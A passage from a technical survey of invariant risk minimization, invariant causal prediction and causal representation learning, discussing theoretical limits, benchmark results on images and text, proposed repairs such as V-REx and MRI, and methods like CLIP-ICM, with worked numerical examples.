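This requirement fails if a tree hides the animal's back and nothing else in the picture separates the species. A cow and a camel then give the same picture, so the share of cows among such pictures is the share at the site, which was 50% at one site and 80% at the other in the example above. The relation between picture and species therefore changes between sites, much as the relation between predictors and outcome changes when a table lacks a cause whose distribution differs between environments. Similarly, if a letter asking for a loan doesn't mention an existing debt, the same letter could come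 from a safe borrower or a risky one.

Labels from annotators are less vulnerable to this. An annotator who sees only the picture cannot respond to a hump hidden behind a tree, so the picture contains everything about the animal that could affect the label. That is no longer true if the annotator also knows where the photographer took the picture.

Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*, found that every paper they knew of that guaranteed the recovery of hidden variables assumed an injective g. They show that this assumption can fail even when every object is visible. The balls in a picture have no inherent order, so if two of them are the same blue, swapping their positions changes the list Z but not a single pixel. A herd of similar cows would cause the same difficulty. They tested an existing method on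 pictures of balls, scoring it by the correlation between the recovered values and the true ones. The score was close to 1 when each ball had its own colour, but when the colours were random it was at most 1/k for k balls, or 0.25 for four.

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) extends the theory to several views of the same scene, each of which may show only some of the hidden variables. For example, a second camera might capture what a tree hides from the first.

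### Stable predictions without the causes

Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, ask whether invariance could reveal the hidden causes under much better conditions. They assume that the target does not cause any of the hidden variables, and that g is injective and the same in every environment. They also assume unlimited data from every possible do-intervention on the hidden variables. The target is

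Y = f(Z) + ε

where f is the causal mechanism and the noise ε has mean zero.

Their first result is encouraging. Let h be any rule that turns a picture into a prediction, and suppose somebody sets the hidden variables to the values a. The picture is then g(a), and the average squared error is

Var(ε) + (f(a) − h(g(a)))²

As in the earlier proof for linear models, the rule h that does best in the worst case makes the second term zero for every a, so it returns f(a) for the picture g(a). Therefore h = f ∘ g⁻¹ on every picture that g can produce, which means that h first works out Z from the picture and then applies f.

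The trouble starts when we try to read the causes off this rule. A network computes h in two steps, a representation followed by a predictor. Take any invertible function Ψ, meaning one that we can undo, and insert it between the steps:

f ∘ g⁻¹ = (f ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ g⁻¹)

The representation is now Ψ(Z) instead of Z, and the predictor undoes the change. Every prediction stays the same in every environment, so we cannot tell from prediction errors which representation is causal. Bing and colleagues would have accepted the hidden variables in a different order or in different units, but Ψ can change them much more than that. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noticed this freedom to change the representation and used it to simplify their training method.

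Two variables are enough to see the problem. Suppose photographs of a house show its size, Z₁, and its state of repair, Z₂, and its price in convenient units is Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + ε. A network could instead learn

- W₁ = Z₁ + Z₂
- W₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)³

No information is lost, because W₁ and the cube root of W₂ give the sum and difference of Z₁ and Z₂. The predictor is now just W₁.

| House | Z₁, Z₂ | Prediction Z₁ + Z₂ | W₁, W₂ | Prediction W₁ |
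|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 4 | 4, 8 | 4 |
| After a renovation | 3, 2 | 5 | 5, 1 | 5 |
| After an extension | 4, 1 | 5 | 5, 27 | 5 |

Here the price is a linear function of the true causes, and also of W₁ and W₂. Bing and colleagues prove that requiring a linear predictor does not force Ψ to be linear, so the mixing can still be nonlinear, which is harder to undo. The requirement constrains only the one combination of hidden variables that determines the prediction, so with ten hidden causes, nine directions remain unconstrained.

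Running ICP on W₁ and W₂ would not help. If the environments varied enough, ICP would report W₁, which is a perfectly stable predictor of the price. But to raise W₁ without changing W₂, a builder would have to enlarge and renovate the house by equal amounts. An estate agent can use either representation to price houses from photographs, even if the houses were recently renovated. To find out what a renovation would add to the price, though, an owner needs either to know which part of the representation is the state of repair or to have a photograph of the finished work.

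Stable prediction may therefore be possible even when the causes can't be found. Bing and colleagues suggest that researchers who mainly want reliable predictions might not need to recover each hidden variable. Those who want the causes need other information. For example, *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of pictures from before and after an intervention. A later section describes this and other added assumptions.

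Even the encouraging result depends on seeing every possible intervention, which would take infinitely many environments. Photographs from a few towns determine h only for houses like those in the photographs. Extending h to other houses requires strong assumptions about its shape, and h is usually nonlinear even when f is linear, because h also has to recover the house's features from the pixels. If every large house in the training photographs is in good repair, the data do not determine what h should predict for a large ruin.

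## Can a network learn features whose relation to the label is stable?

ICP can only keep or drop whole columns, which helps little when each column is a pixel. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, lets a neural network compute its own features from the raw input and trains it to use those whose relation to the label is stable.

### One classifier for every environment

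Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average error over the pooled data from all environments. IRM adds a condition. It splits the network into a representation Φ, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. The aim is to

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over environments e of R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

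where R_e is the average error in environment e. The first line rewards accuracy and the second requires stability. In the cow and camel example, no single classifier based on background is the best one at both sites, so the representation has to leave the background out. A representation that gives every picture the same number could meet the second condition, but its error would be high.

For the usual measures of error, the condition means that the average of Y given Φ(X) is the same in every environment where that value of Φ(X) occurs. ICP requires the whole conditional distribution of Y to be the same. IRM's condition can therefore still hold when the amount of noise in Y changes between environments, but such a change makes ICP reject a true cause.

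The problem has two levels, because judging a single Φ means finding the best classifier for it in every environment. That is too slow for a large network. In the practical version, IRMv1, Φ gives the prediction itself and w is just a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1. Training minimises

the sum over e of [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if we multiplied every prediction by slightly more than 1. If it is zero, no such rescaling would help. For squared error, the slope is proportional to the average of Φ(X) × (Φ(X) − Y). λ sets the weight of this penalty, and setting λ = 0 gives ERM.

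We can try this on the two mixtures that defeated ICP, A = Z₁ + Z₂ and B = Z₁ − Z₂, where Z₁ is the cause of Y and Z₂ is its effect. By weighting A and B, a network can output any combination aZ₁ + bZ₂. The slopes in the two environments are zero if

- a² + 2ab + 3b² = a + 2b
- 4a² + 8ab + 9b² = 4a + 5b

Subtracting four times the first equation from the second leaves b² = b, so b is 0 or 1. If b is 1, no real number a solves the first equation. If b is 0, then a is 0 or 1. So the only two candidates are a network that always predicts zero and one that predicts Z₁, and the second has the smaller error. With a large λ, IRM finds the cause here, even though no column contains it.

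### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so nobody can predict the label from the digit with more than 75% accuracy. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

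Colour is therefore the better clue in training and a very bad one in the test.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone | 85% | 10% |

IRM comes close to the greyscale network, which cannot use colour. This is impressive because nothing in the method identifies colour as the problem. But the comparison favours IRM. As Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the IRM researchers tried many random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training *and* test environments. They chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily. In a real application, nobody has labelled data from the test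 environment to use for choosing settings.

### What IRM gives up

IRM has no hypothesis test and therefore no significance level α. Training makes its penalty small, but no threshold on the penalty separates a stable relation from an unstable one. If no set of predictors is stable, ICP usually rejects every set, which warns the user, while IRM still returns a trained network.

It also doesn't return a list of causes. We know the network in the experiment relied on the digit because the experimenters designed the data so that only the digit and the colour could matter. In a network trained on photographs, the stable feature is some function of all the pixels, and Bing and colleagues showed that many different representations give the same predictions.

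In exchange, IRM can handle raw inputs and may cope better with small violations of its assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that if the true relation is only approximately stable, IRM should return an approximately stable predictor. But if the sample is large, ICP's test may reject the true causes because of a tiny instability.

The original paper does have a theorem for the linear case, where the inputs are a linear mixture of stable and unstable variables. With d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent combinations of them, a predictor that is stable across roughly

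d − r + d/r

sufficiently different training environments is stable in all environments. For 100 inputs and r = 10, that is 100 environments, and for r = 50 it is 52. The paper calls this pessimistic, since two environments were enough in Colored MNIST. It has no comparable theorem for nonlinear networks, which are the reason for using IRM in the first place.

### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds in a simple model of pictures. The label y is 1 or −1. Each picture has some invariant features and d_e non-invariant ones, and all of them are normal variables:

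- invariant features = y × μ_c + noise
- non-invariant features = y × μ_e + noise

The means μ_c are the same in every environment, while the means μ_e and the amount of noise in the non-invariant features can vary. A function f turns all the features into a picture without losing information. The data are unlimited, so any failure comes from the objective rather than from a small sample.

If f is linear, the result depends on the number of environments. With more than d_e environments, and barring exact coincidences, every useful linear representation that meets IRM's condition ignores the non-invariant features. With d_e environments or fewer, if their means are linearly independent, some representation that uses non-invariant features also meets the condition and has lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Even an exact solution to IRM's optimization problem will then use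 non-invariant features.

For example, suppose d_e = 2. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal numbers of each. The invariant feature is shape, and the other two are the greenness of the background and the brightness of the light. Every feature has independent noise of variance 1. The table gives the means for cows, and the means for camels are their negatives.

| | Shape | Greenness | Brightness | Greenness + brightness |
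|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training site 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New site | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Greenness and brightness each have an unstable relation to the species, but their sum has the same distribution for cows at both training sites, and likewise for camels. The same classifier based on the sum is therefore optimal for that feature at both sites, and IRM's condition holds. Shape alone is right 84% of the time at every site. At the training sites, the sum alone is right 98% of the time, and shape and the sum together are right 99% of the time, but their combined accuracy falls to 7% at the new site.

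A third training site would solve the problem. If greenness and brightness both had mean 2 there, their sum would have mean 4, and no other weighting of the two would give the same mean at all three sites.

ICP would not make this mistake if it had the three features as separate columns, because every set that contains greenness or brightness fails its stability test. It would report nothing, since the label causes the features and the empty set passes. IRM recovered Z₁ from the mixtures above because it can combine features, but here that ability lets it build a combination that only looks stable.

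Photographs probably have far more than two non-invariant features, if we count everything about the background, weather, camera and season. Most collections have only a few labelled environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore think real data is unlikely to pass the threshold.

### A rule that changes outside the training data

More environments do not solve the problem in the same way if f is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor by drawing a ball around the average non-invariant features of each class in each training environment. Together, the balls hold almost all the training pictures. The predictor uses only the invariant features for pictures inside the balls, but it uses all the features for pictures outside them, exactly as ERM would.

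With many features, hardly any training pictures fall outside the balls. Suppose there are 100 non-invariant features with noise variance 1. A typical picture is then about 10 away from the average for its class. If the balls have a radius of about 14, fewer than four training pictures in a million fall outside them, by the theorem's bound. IRM's penalty for this predictor is therefore close to zero, and telling the predictor apart from an invariant one would take an enormous sample.

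If a new environment is far enough from the training environments, nearly all of its pictures fall outside. With two training environments, a distance of 34 between the new average and every training average is enough to put about 98% of the new pictures outside. Spread over 100 features, that distance is only 3.4 standard deviations per feature. For the pictures that fall outside, the predictor is the same as ERM. If the new environment also reverses the link between background and label strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 95% of the time.

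If the training environments covered the whole range of possible backgrounds, there would be no backgrounds far from the training data where the second rule could apply, but then ERM should do well too. IRM would therefore add little in the situation it is meant for. The theorem shows that a bad solution exists and that the objective scores it almost the same as a good one. It does not show that training a real network would produce the bad one, and networks often learn simpler rules than this.

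### What the penalty misses

The results above concern IRM's condition. Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem, which is that the gradient penalty can be zero even when the condition does not hold.

They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, the digit class and the colour, and a label of 1 or −1. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment, and the colour disagrees with it in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The invariant predictor uses only the digit and outputs 0.8 or −0.8, the average label for that digit class. But among predictors with zero penalty, the one with the lowest training error also uses colour.

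| Digit and colour both point to 1, or only the digit does | Both | Only the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Average label, first environment | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| Average label, second environment | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| Output of the invariant predictor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output of the zero-penalty predictor | 0.956 | 0.294 |

The averages in the first two rows differ between environments, so a representation that separates these two cases is not invariant. The zero-penalty predictor is too confident when the clues agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The penalty depends on only one average per environment, and the two errors cancel exactly in that average in both environments.

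When the colour is wrong 90% of the time, half the average squared error is 0.18 for the invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the zero-penalty predictor. Strengthening the penalty therefore gives a worse result than using none. Adding training environments does not help if the colour is wrong in less than 28% of cases in each. All three predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers here, because the digit is the stronger clue, and differ only in their confidence. The damage was smaller with real images and a neural network, where IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST and did about as well as ERM on this version.

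In small samples, the stability condition may also fail to hold exactly. Suppose the digit predicts the wrong label in exactly 25% of cases in each of three environments, but the figures in the samples are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small deviations for the colour. No useful predictor then meets the condition exactly, and a method that enforces a zero penalty returns the constant zero. The weight λ therefore has to be large enough to stop the predictor from using the colour, but small enough to let it use the digit. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

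### Benchmarks on real photographs

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM, IRM and seven other methods on seven image collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also co-written the IRM paper. They held out one environment of each collection at a time and trained on the rest. Every method used the same network, the same random search over settings and, except on the digits, the same random changes to the images. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

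They also compared three ways of choosing the settings, and on Colored MNIST this choice mattered more than the method. (The figures for Colored MNIST are averages over all three environments, each hidden in turn, so they are not comparable with those in the original experiment.)

| Data for choosing the settings | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven collections, ERM | All seven collections, IRM |
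|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers chose its settings with data from the hidden environment. A network that uses colour scores well on held-out images from the training environments, so choosing settings by that score favours those under which IRM has the least effect. On the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, the first selection method gave an accuracy of 47.2% for ERM and 47.9% for IRM. None of the eight alternatives beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection method.

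This 2020 comparison used the networks of that time and doesn't show that stable features are useless. The environments in several of the collections are styles, such as photographs and cartoons. Changing the style changes how the pictures look but probably not which features indicate the label, so IRM may have little unstable information to remove.

Later evidence supports this. IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts that included text, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study on judging whether one sentence implies another. IRM helped little there when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Nastl and Hardt found that on tabular data, too, IRM did not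 beat ordinary training on well-chosen columns.

### Proposed repairs

Several researchers have kept the aim of IRM and replaced its penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) starts from the observation that a predictor based on an unstable feature usually has different errors in different environments. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour alone is wrong in 20% of training cases in one environment and 10% in the other, while a rule based on the digit is wrong in 25% in both. Colour has the lower average error and also the lower worst-case error. But suppose the difference between the two environments continued in the same direction. We can extrapolate by giving the worse environment a weight of 2 and the better one a weight of −1:

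- colour: 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%
- digit: 2 × 25% − 25% = 25%

Now the digit wins. A simpler version, V-REx, minimises the total error plus β times the variance of the errors across environments.

Unlike IRM, this approach can also help when only the distribution of the pictures changes, because it gives more weight in training to the environments where the network's error is high. Equalising the errors is a mistake, however, when some environments are noisier than others. In the earlier regression example, where σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the cause X₁ predicts Y with errors of 10 and 20. The effect X₂ predicts it with an error of 1 in both, so V-REx would choose the effect. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) thought V-REx had too little theoretical support and changed its penalty slightly to provide some, but their version also finds an invariant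 predictor only under certain conditions.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) keeps IRM's condition and limits how much information the representation may hold. This might help when, for example, shape determines the species exactly. A representation with both shape and background still meets IRM's condition, because the background adds no information about the species once we know the shape. The limit on information favors dropping the background. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the resulting guarantees for classification rest on more specific assumptions than the original theory for regression.

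In 2022, Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reversed the condition. IRM requires the average label given the network's output to be stable, while their method, MRI, requires the average output given the label to be stable. The practical version requires only that

the average of Φ(X) × Y is the same in every environment

In the two-bit example, the output is *a* when both clues point to 1 and *b* when only the digit does. The requirement becomes 0.7*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.65*a* + 0.15*b*, which holds only if *a* = *b*. The output then depends on the digit alone, so MRI avoids the gradient penalty's error. In linear problems the requirement is also linear, so there is a single best solution, whereas IRMv1 can get stuck in one of several solutions.

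MRI requires the distributions of the labels and of the invariant features to be the same in every environment. In the linear case, it still needs more environments than there are non-invariant features.

The next table shows how these conditions differ on four of the examples above. It gives the feature each method would use with unlimited data, a linear predictor and a penalty forced to be exactly zero.

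| What differs between the two environments | IRMv1 | V-REx | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the cause and of the noise in the effect (Z₁ and Z₂) | cause | cause | a multiple of Z₂ − Z₁ |
| σ² is 10, then 20 (X₁ and X₂) | cause | effect | none |
| Colour is wrong in 20%, then 25% of cases | digit and colour | digit | digit |
| Greenness and brightness trade places | shape and background | shape and background | shape and background |

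No method is right in every row, and all three fail in the last one. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results extend to the alternatives to IRM that existed at the time. As with the methods for hidden confounders, a user would need to know what kind of change to expect before choosing a method.

Huh and Baidya tested MRI on Colored MNIST and on images made of two overlapping wave patterns, a coarse one with a stable relation to the label and a fine one with an unstable relation. On the wave patterns, MRI was right on about 86% of test images, the same as a network trained on data in which the fine pattern was uninformative. ERM got 50%. On the original Colored MNIST, IRM was right on 23% of test images when training used the usual squared penalty for violating the constraint. When training also kept a running total of the violations and corrected for it, IRM reached 66% and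 MRI 65%. So some of IRM's poor results may come from how it was optimised rather than from the idea itself. But neither method significantly improved on ERM for the camera-trap pictures or for another collection of real photographs, where the environments may overlap too little.

### Planted shortcuts in text

The most favourable recent evidence comes from text. Grunenwald and colleagues tested how well IRM works when some words predict the label only by accident. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and left the model unchanged. For both ERM and IRM, they trained only a single linear layer on top, so the comparison isolates the effect of IRM's penalty.

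There were three tasks: deciding whether a book review is helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task the researchers made a misleading clue in three ways:

- **From the label.** They inserted a marker word that matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the labels wrong, so that the text itself was a less reliable clue.
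- **From a common cause.** A hidden coin toss influenced the label in the same way everywhere. A planted feature copied the coin with 1% errors in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **From selection.** They planted nothing, but kept more of the texts in which some existing feature matched the label, so that it matched in 70% and then 90%.

In the test data, they reversed the clue completely. The table gives the accuracy of ERM and then of IRM on those data.

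| Source of the clue | Helpful reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. On new texts from the training environments, it did worse in all nine, by 2 to 12 points, because it ignored a clue that still works there. A small difference between the environments was often enough for IRM to start discarding the clue, and larger differences helped more. With no difference, IRM did no better than ERM, as expected.

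The film task is anti-causal, since the genre influences how somebody writes the description. IRM worked there because the researchers kept the proportions of thrillers and romances equal in every environment. That avoided the problem that a changing mix of cows and camels caused earlier.

These results are compatible with the negative theory. Each experiment had two environments and one deliberately varied clue. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, two environments are enough when there is only one non-invariant feature. A linear layer on fixed numbers also has little capacity to follow one rule near the training data and another elsewhere. A language model whose weights all change during training has much more capacity to do so, and the study did not test one.

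Two further experiments used less artificial clues. In the first, the model had to predict which of two professions a person had, one mostly male and the other mostly female, from biographies in a collection of 397,000. Gender matched the usual pattern in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test data reversed the pattern. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text offers fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM got only 47%, which is better than ERM's 8% but below the 50% expected from guessing.

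The link between gender and profession is natural, but the researchers created the environments by resampling the biographies using each person's recorded gender. Anyone who can do that already knows that gender is the misleading feature, and could instead balance the training data so that gender no longer predicts profession. The study did not compare IRM with such methods.

The second experiment used clues with a meaning of their own, the names of actors. The researchers paired Morgan Freeman's name with positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. The inserted names always matched the sentiment in one training environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other. On test reviews with a misleading name, ERM was 57% accurate and IRM with λ = 100 was 67% accurate. But on reviews with no inserted name, IRM's accuracy was 72%, compared with 76% for ERM. With λ = 10, IRM scored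 slightly higher than ERM over all the test reviews, 74.5% against 73.9%, but the names still influenced its answers considerably.

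## What can still be done with the approach on images and text?

IRM works on raw inputs, but it doesn't provide ICP's list of causes or its limit on how often that list includes false ones. Researchers have tried four other approaches. Each needs a source of variables and environments, and each assumes, in some form, that nothing relevant is missing.

| Approach | Variables | Environments | What has to be complete | Limit of α on false causes |
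|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract features, then run ICP | people or a model fill in a table | recorded settings, such as hospitals | the table has every cause, without errors | yes, if that holds |
| Project a pretrained representation | directions in the representation | edited copies of pictures or captions | the representation is a linear mixture of all hidden factors | no |
| Recover the hidden variables | a network learns them | interventions on the hidden variables | the input determines every hidden variable | no |
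| Train on pairs | none | pairs that differ in an irrelevant attribute | the pairs cover every misleading attribute | no |

### Extracting features first

The most direct approach is to have people or a model record named features of each input in a table, and then run ICP on the table. Suppose a bank's staff approve or reject loans after reading letters from applicants, and we want to know what in the letters affects their decisions. The text causes the decision here, as ICP requires. A language model could record whether each letter mentions a debt, a steady job or an earlier loan, and the bank's branches could be the environments.

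The trouble is that the model will make mistakes. Suppose it is wrong about debts in 10% of letters, whether or not they mention one:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that mention a debt | 50% | 20% |
| Approved, if the letter mentions no debt | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, if the letter mentions a debt | 20% | 20% |
| Approved, if the model recorded no debt | 74% | 78% |
| Approved, if the model recorded a debt | 26% | 38% |

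The staff treat debts the same way at both branches, but the recorded feature fails the stability test because a larger share of the recorded debts are false alarms at Branch B, where few letters mention a debt. The empty set also fails, since the branches approve 50% and 68% of letters, so ICP reports nothing. Causal Dantzig can handle some kinds of measurement error, but not this kind, because the error in a yes-or-no feature depends on its true value. It would estimate that a debt lowers the chance of approval by 75 percentage points, while the true figure is 60.

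A feature that nobody thought to extract, such as the tone of the letter, is a missing cause like any other. If the staff see only the letter, a longer list of features might include the missing one, but ICP would then have many more sets of features to test. The model that extracts the features also shouldn't be given the decision, because it may then record features that nearly copy it, and ICP can mistake those for causes.

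### Asking a language model about patients

Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, ran ICP on correlations inferred from a language model's answers to questions about multiple sclerosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

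The researchers estimated the correlations indirectly, because direct requests produced answers that varied a lot from one attempt to the next. They wrote a prompt describing three invented patients, with one measurement, such as lung capacity, for all three and a second, such as past smoking, for Patient 3 only. The model then had to classify Patient 3 as more like Patient 1 or Patient 2. The more easily the smoking figure changes the answer, the stronger the implied correlation. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the answers, then repeated the process with the two measurements swapped. Multiplying the ratios of weights from the two regressions gives roughly the squared correlation.

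The environments were also prompts. The three for COPD described long-term smokers, nonsmoking city residents who breathe polluted air, and rural patients from an obesity clinic. Kabus and colleagues computed regression weights from the correlations and tested whether the weights were the same in all three environments. The table gives the p-values for three of the five lung measurements.

| Set | Gas transfer (DLCO) | Total lung capacity | Airway resistance (R5-R20) |
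|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.720 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| Air pollution | under 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Body mass index | under 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| Smoking, air pollution | under 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.015 |
| Smoking, body mass index | under 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Air pollution, body mass index | under 0.001 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| All three | under 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| ICP reports | smoking | air pollution | body mass index |

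Kabus and colleagues find these links plausible, though they call the one for air pollution tentative. The statistical support is weak. The results for lung capacity and airway resistance depend on p-values just above 0.05, and both would disappear at the threshold of 0.1 that Peters and colleagues used for yeast. The result for gas transfer is odd because smoking passes easily by itself but fails when air pollution is added. A patient's lungs cannot affect the air outside, so if smoking were the complete set of causes, the larger set should pass too, unless some hidden cause links pollution to gas transfer.

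The study also reports tests only for non-empty sets. If none of the three candidates affects a measurement, the true set of causes is the empty set, and ICP's error guarantee requires testing it. For a fourth measurement, FEV1/FVC, ICP found no cause, although smoking is known to affect it. The paper attributes this to the method being conservative, but all seven sets failed the test, which usually means an assumption is wrong.

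Above all, these tests use the model's answers and no patient data. Kabus and colleagues say that the method recovers associations implied by the model rather than empirical ones. The sample size is the number of questions, so the researchers could narrow every confidence interval by asking more of them, without examining any patients. If smoking passes, the model's answers about smoking and gas transfer are consistent across three descriptions of a population. That consistency may reflect good medical studies in the training data, or just a sentence that many textbooks repeat. The result could suggest a hypothesis to test on real patients.

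*Against All Likelihood* (2026) also treats the context of a question, such as a persona, an academic discipline or a language, as an environment. Its procedure is to ask a model for different perspectives on a question, collect an answer from each, and ask the model what is invariant across the answers. The paper notes that the result is limited by the range of contexts the model comes up with. The model's judgement also replaces a statistical test, so there is no level α.

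### Projecting a pretrained representation

CLIP, a model that matches images to text, turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers. It classifies a picture by finding the class description, such as "a photo of a camel", whose list is most similar to the picture's. *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIP-ICM, a method that searches these lists for a part whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions change.

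Some methods assume that a picture comes from invariant factors, such as the shape of a bird's wings, and variant factors, such as how its feathers look by day or by night. The label affects both kinds, but the environment affects only the variant ones. Because all these factors are effects of the label, the aim is to predict the label reliably across environments rather than to find its causes.

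If each picture determines all its factors, and CLIP's similarity scores agree with those of an ideal model on enough pairs of descriptions, then every number in the list CLIP produces for a picture is a weighted sum of the factors. A linear projection can then remove the variant factors. Nobody can check that agreement directly, because nobody has the ideal model. Song and colleagues argue that CLIP's strong performance suggests the condition can hold.

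Finding the projection takes interventional data, which here means pairs of inputs with the same invariant factors but different variant ones. Suppose there are only two factors, shape s and light l, and CLIP's two numbers are s + l and s − l. A bright and a dim picture of the same animal, with s = 1 and l = 1 or −1, give (2, 0) and (0, 2). A projection that gives both pictures the same value has to weight the two numbers equally, and half their sum is s. For longer lists, the method chooses the matrix A that minimises

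‖Z − AAᵀZ‖² + λ‖Aᵀ(Z − Z′)‖²

Z contains the lists for the original inputs, and Z′ contains those for the changed copies. The columns of A are perpendicular and have length 1. The first term preserves as much information as possible, and the second removes what differs within pairs. CLIP does not change.

Song and colleagues made the changed copies by altering colours, removing colour or blurring. They also used one model to write captions for the pictures and a language model to edit the captions. What counts as invariant therefore depends on the choice of edits. Blurring a picture of a cow on a beach does not remove the beach, and removing colour would discard a useful cue for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

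They tested the method on five image collections, hiding one environment at a time.

| Method | Average of five collections | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 68.2% | 34.2% |
| CLIP-ICM, using class descriptions | 76.4% | 52.5% |
| CLIP with a trained linear classifier | 74.4% | 60.2% |
| CLIP-ICM with a trained linear classifier | 80.6% | 66.5% |

The best competing method averaged 78.6%. On the camera-trap pictures, a linear classifier trained at the hidden site reached 83.0%, so the projection closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The gain over ordinary training was much larger than IRM's on pictures from the same source. But the main comparison doesn't include a plain classifier trained on the same edited copies, so part of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the projection. The method also has no test for whether the remaining directions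 are invariant.

### Recovering the hidden variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden variables behind a picture. Bing and colleagues proved that stable predictions alone do not determine these variables, so the methods add assumptions about how the environments differ. If a method recovers every variable but not their original order or units, ICP can still use the results as columns, because changing the units does not affect which sets are stable. Errors in the recovery would cause the same problem as the misread letters.

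The number of environments required depends heavily on the other assumptions. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) assume that the d hidden variables affect one another linearly and that every measured number is a weighted sum of them. A number of environments proportional to log d is then enough, whereas interventions on one variable at a time require at least a number proportional to d. Each environment may change many variables, and researchers don't need to know which. But for any two hidden variables, each must change in some environment where the other doesn't. Six environments can do this for 20 variables if each variable changes in a different set of three. The method also needs an environment without interventions, and a change in noise levels that differs from variable to variable.

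Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for finite samples, which is unusual in this field. But pixels are not weighted sums of the things in a picture, so the bounds do not cover ordinary photographs. The bounds seem to fit better with the gene experiments the paper mentions, which disturb several genes at once.

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow hidden variables to turn into pixels in any smooth way that loses no information. For n hidden variables with normal noise, one of their conditions calls for

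2n + m + 1

sufficiently different environments, where m is the number of pairs of variables that remain dependent given all the others. That is 9 environments for a chain of three variables and 30 for a chain of ten, and a further condition raises the number. Even then, each recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its parents. The experiments in the paper are simulations.

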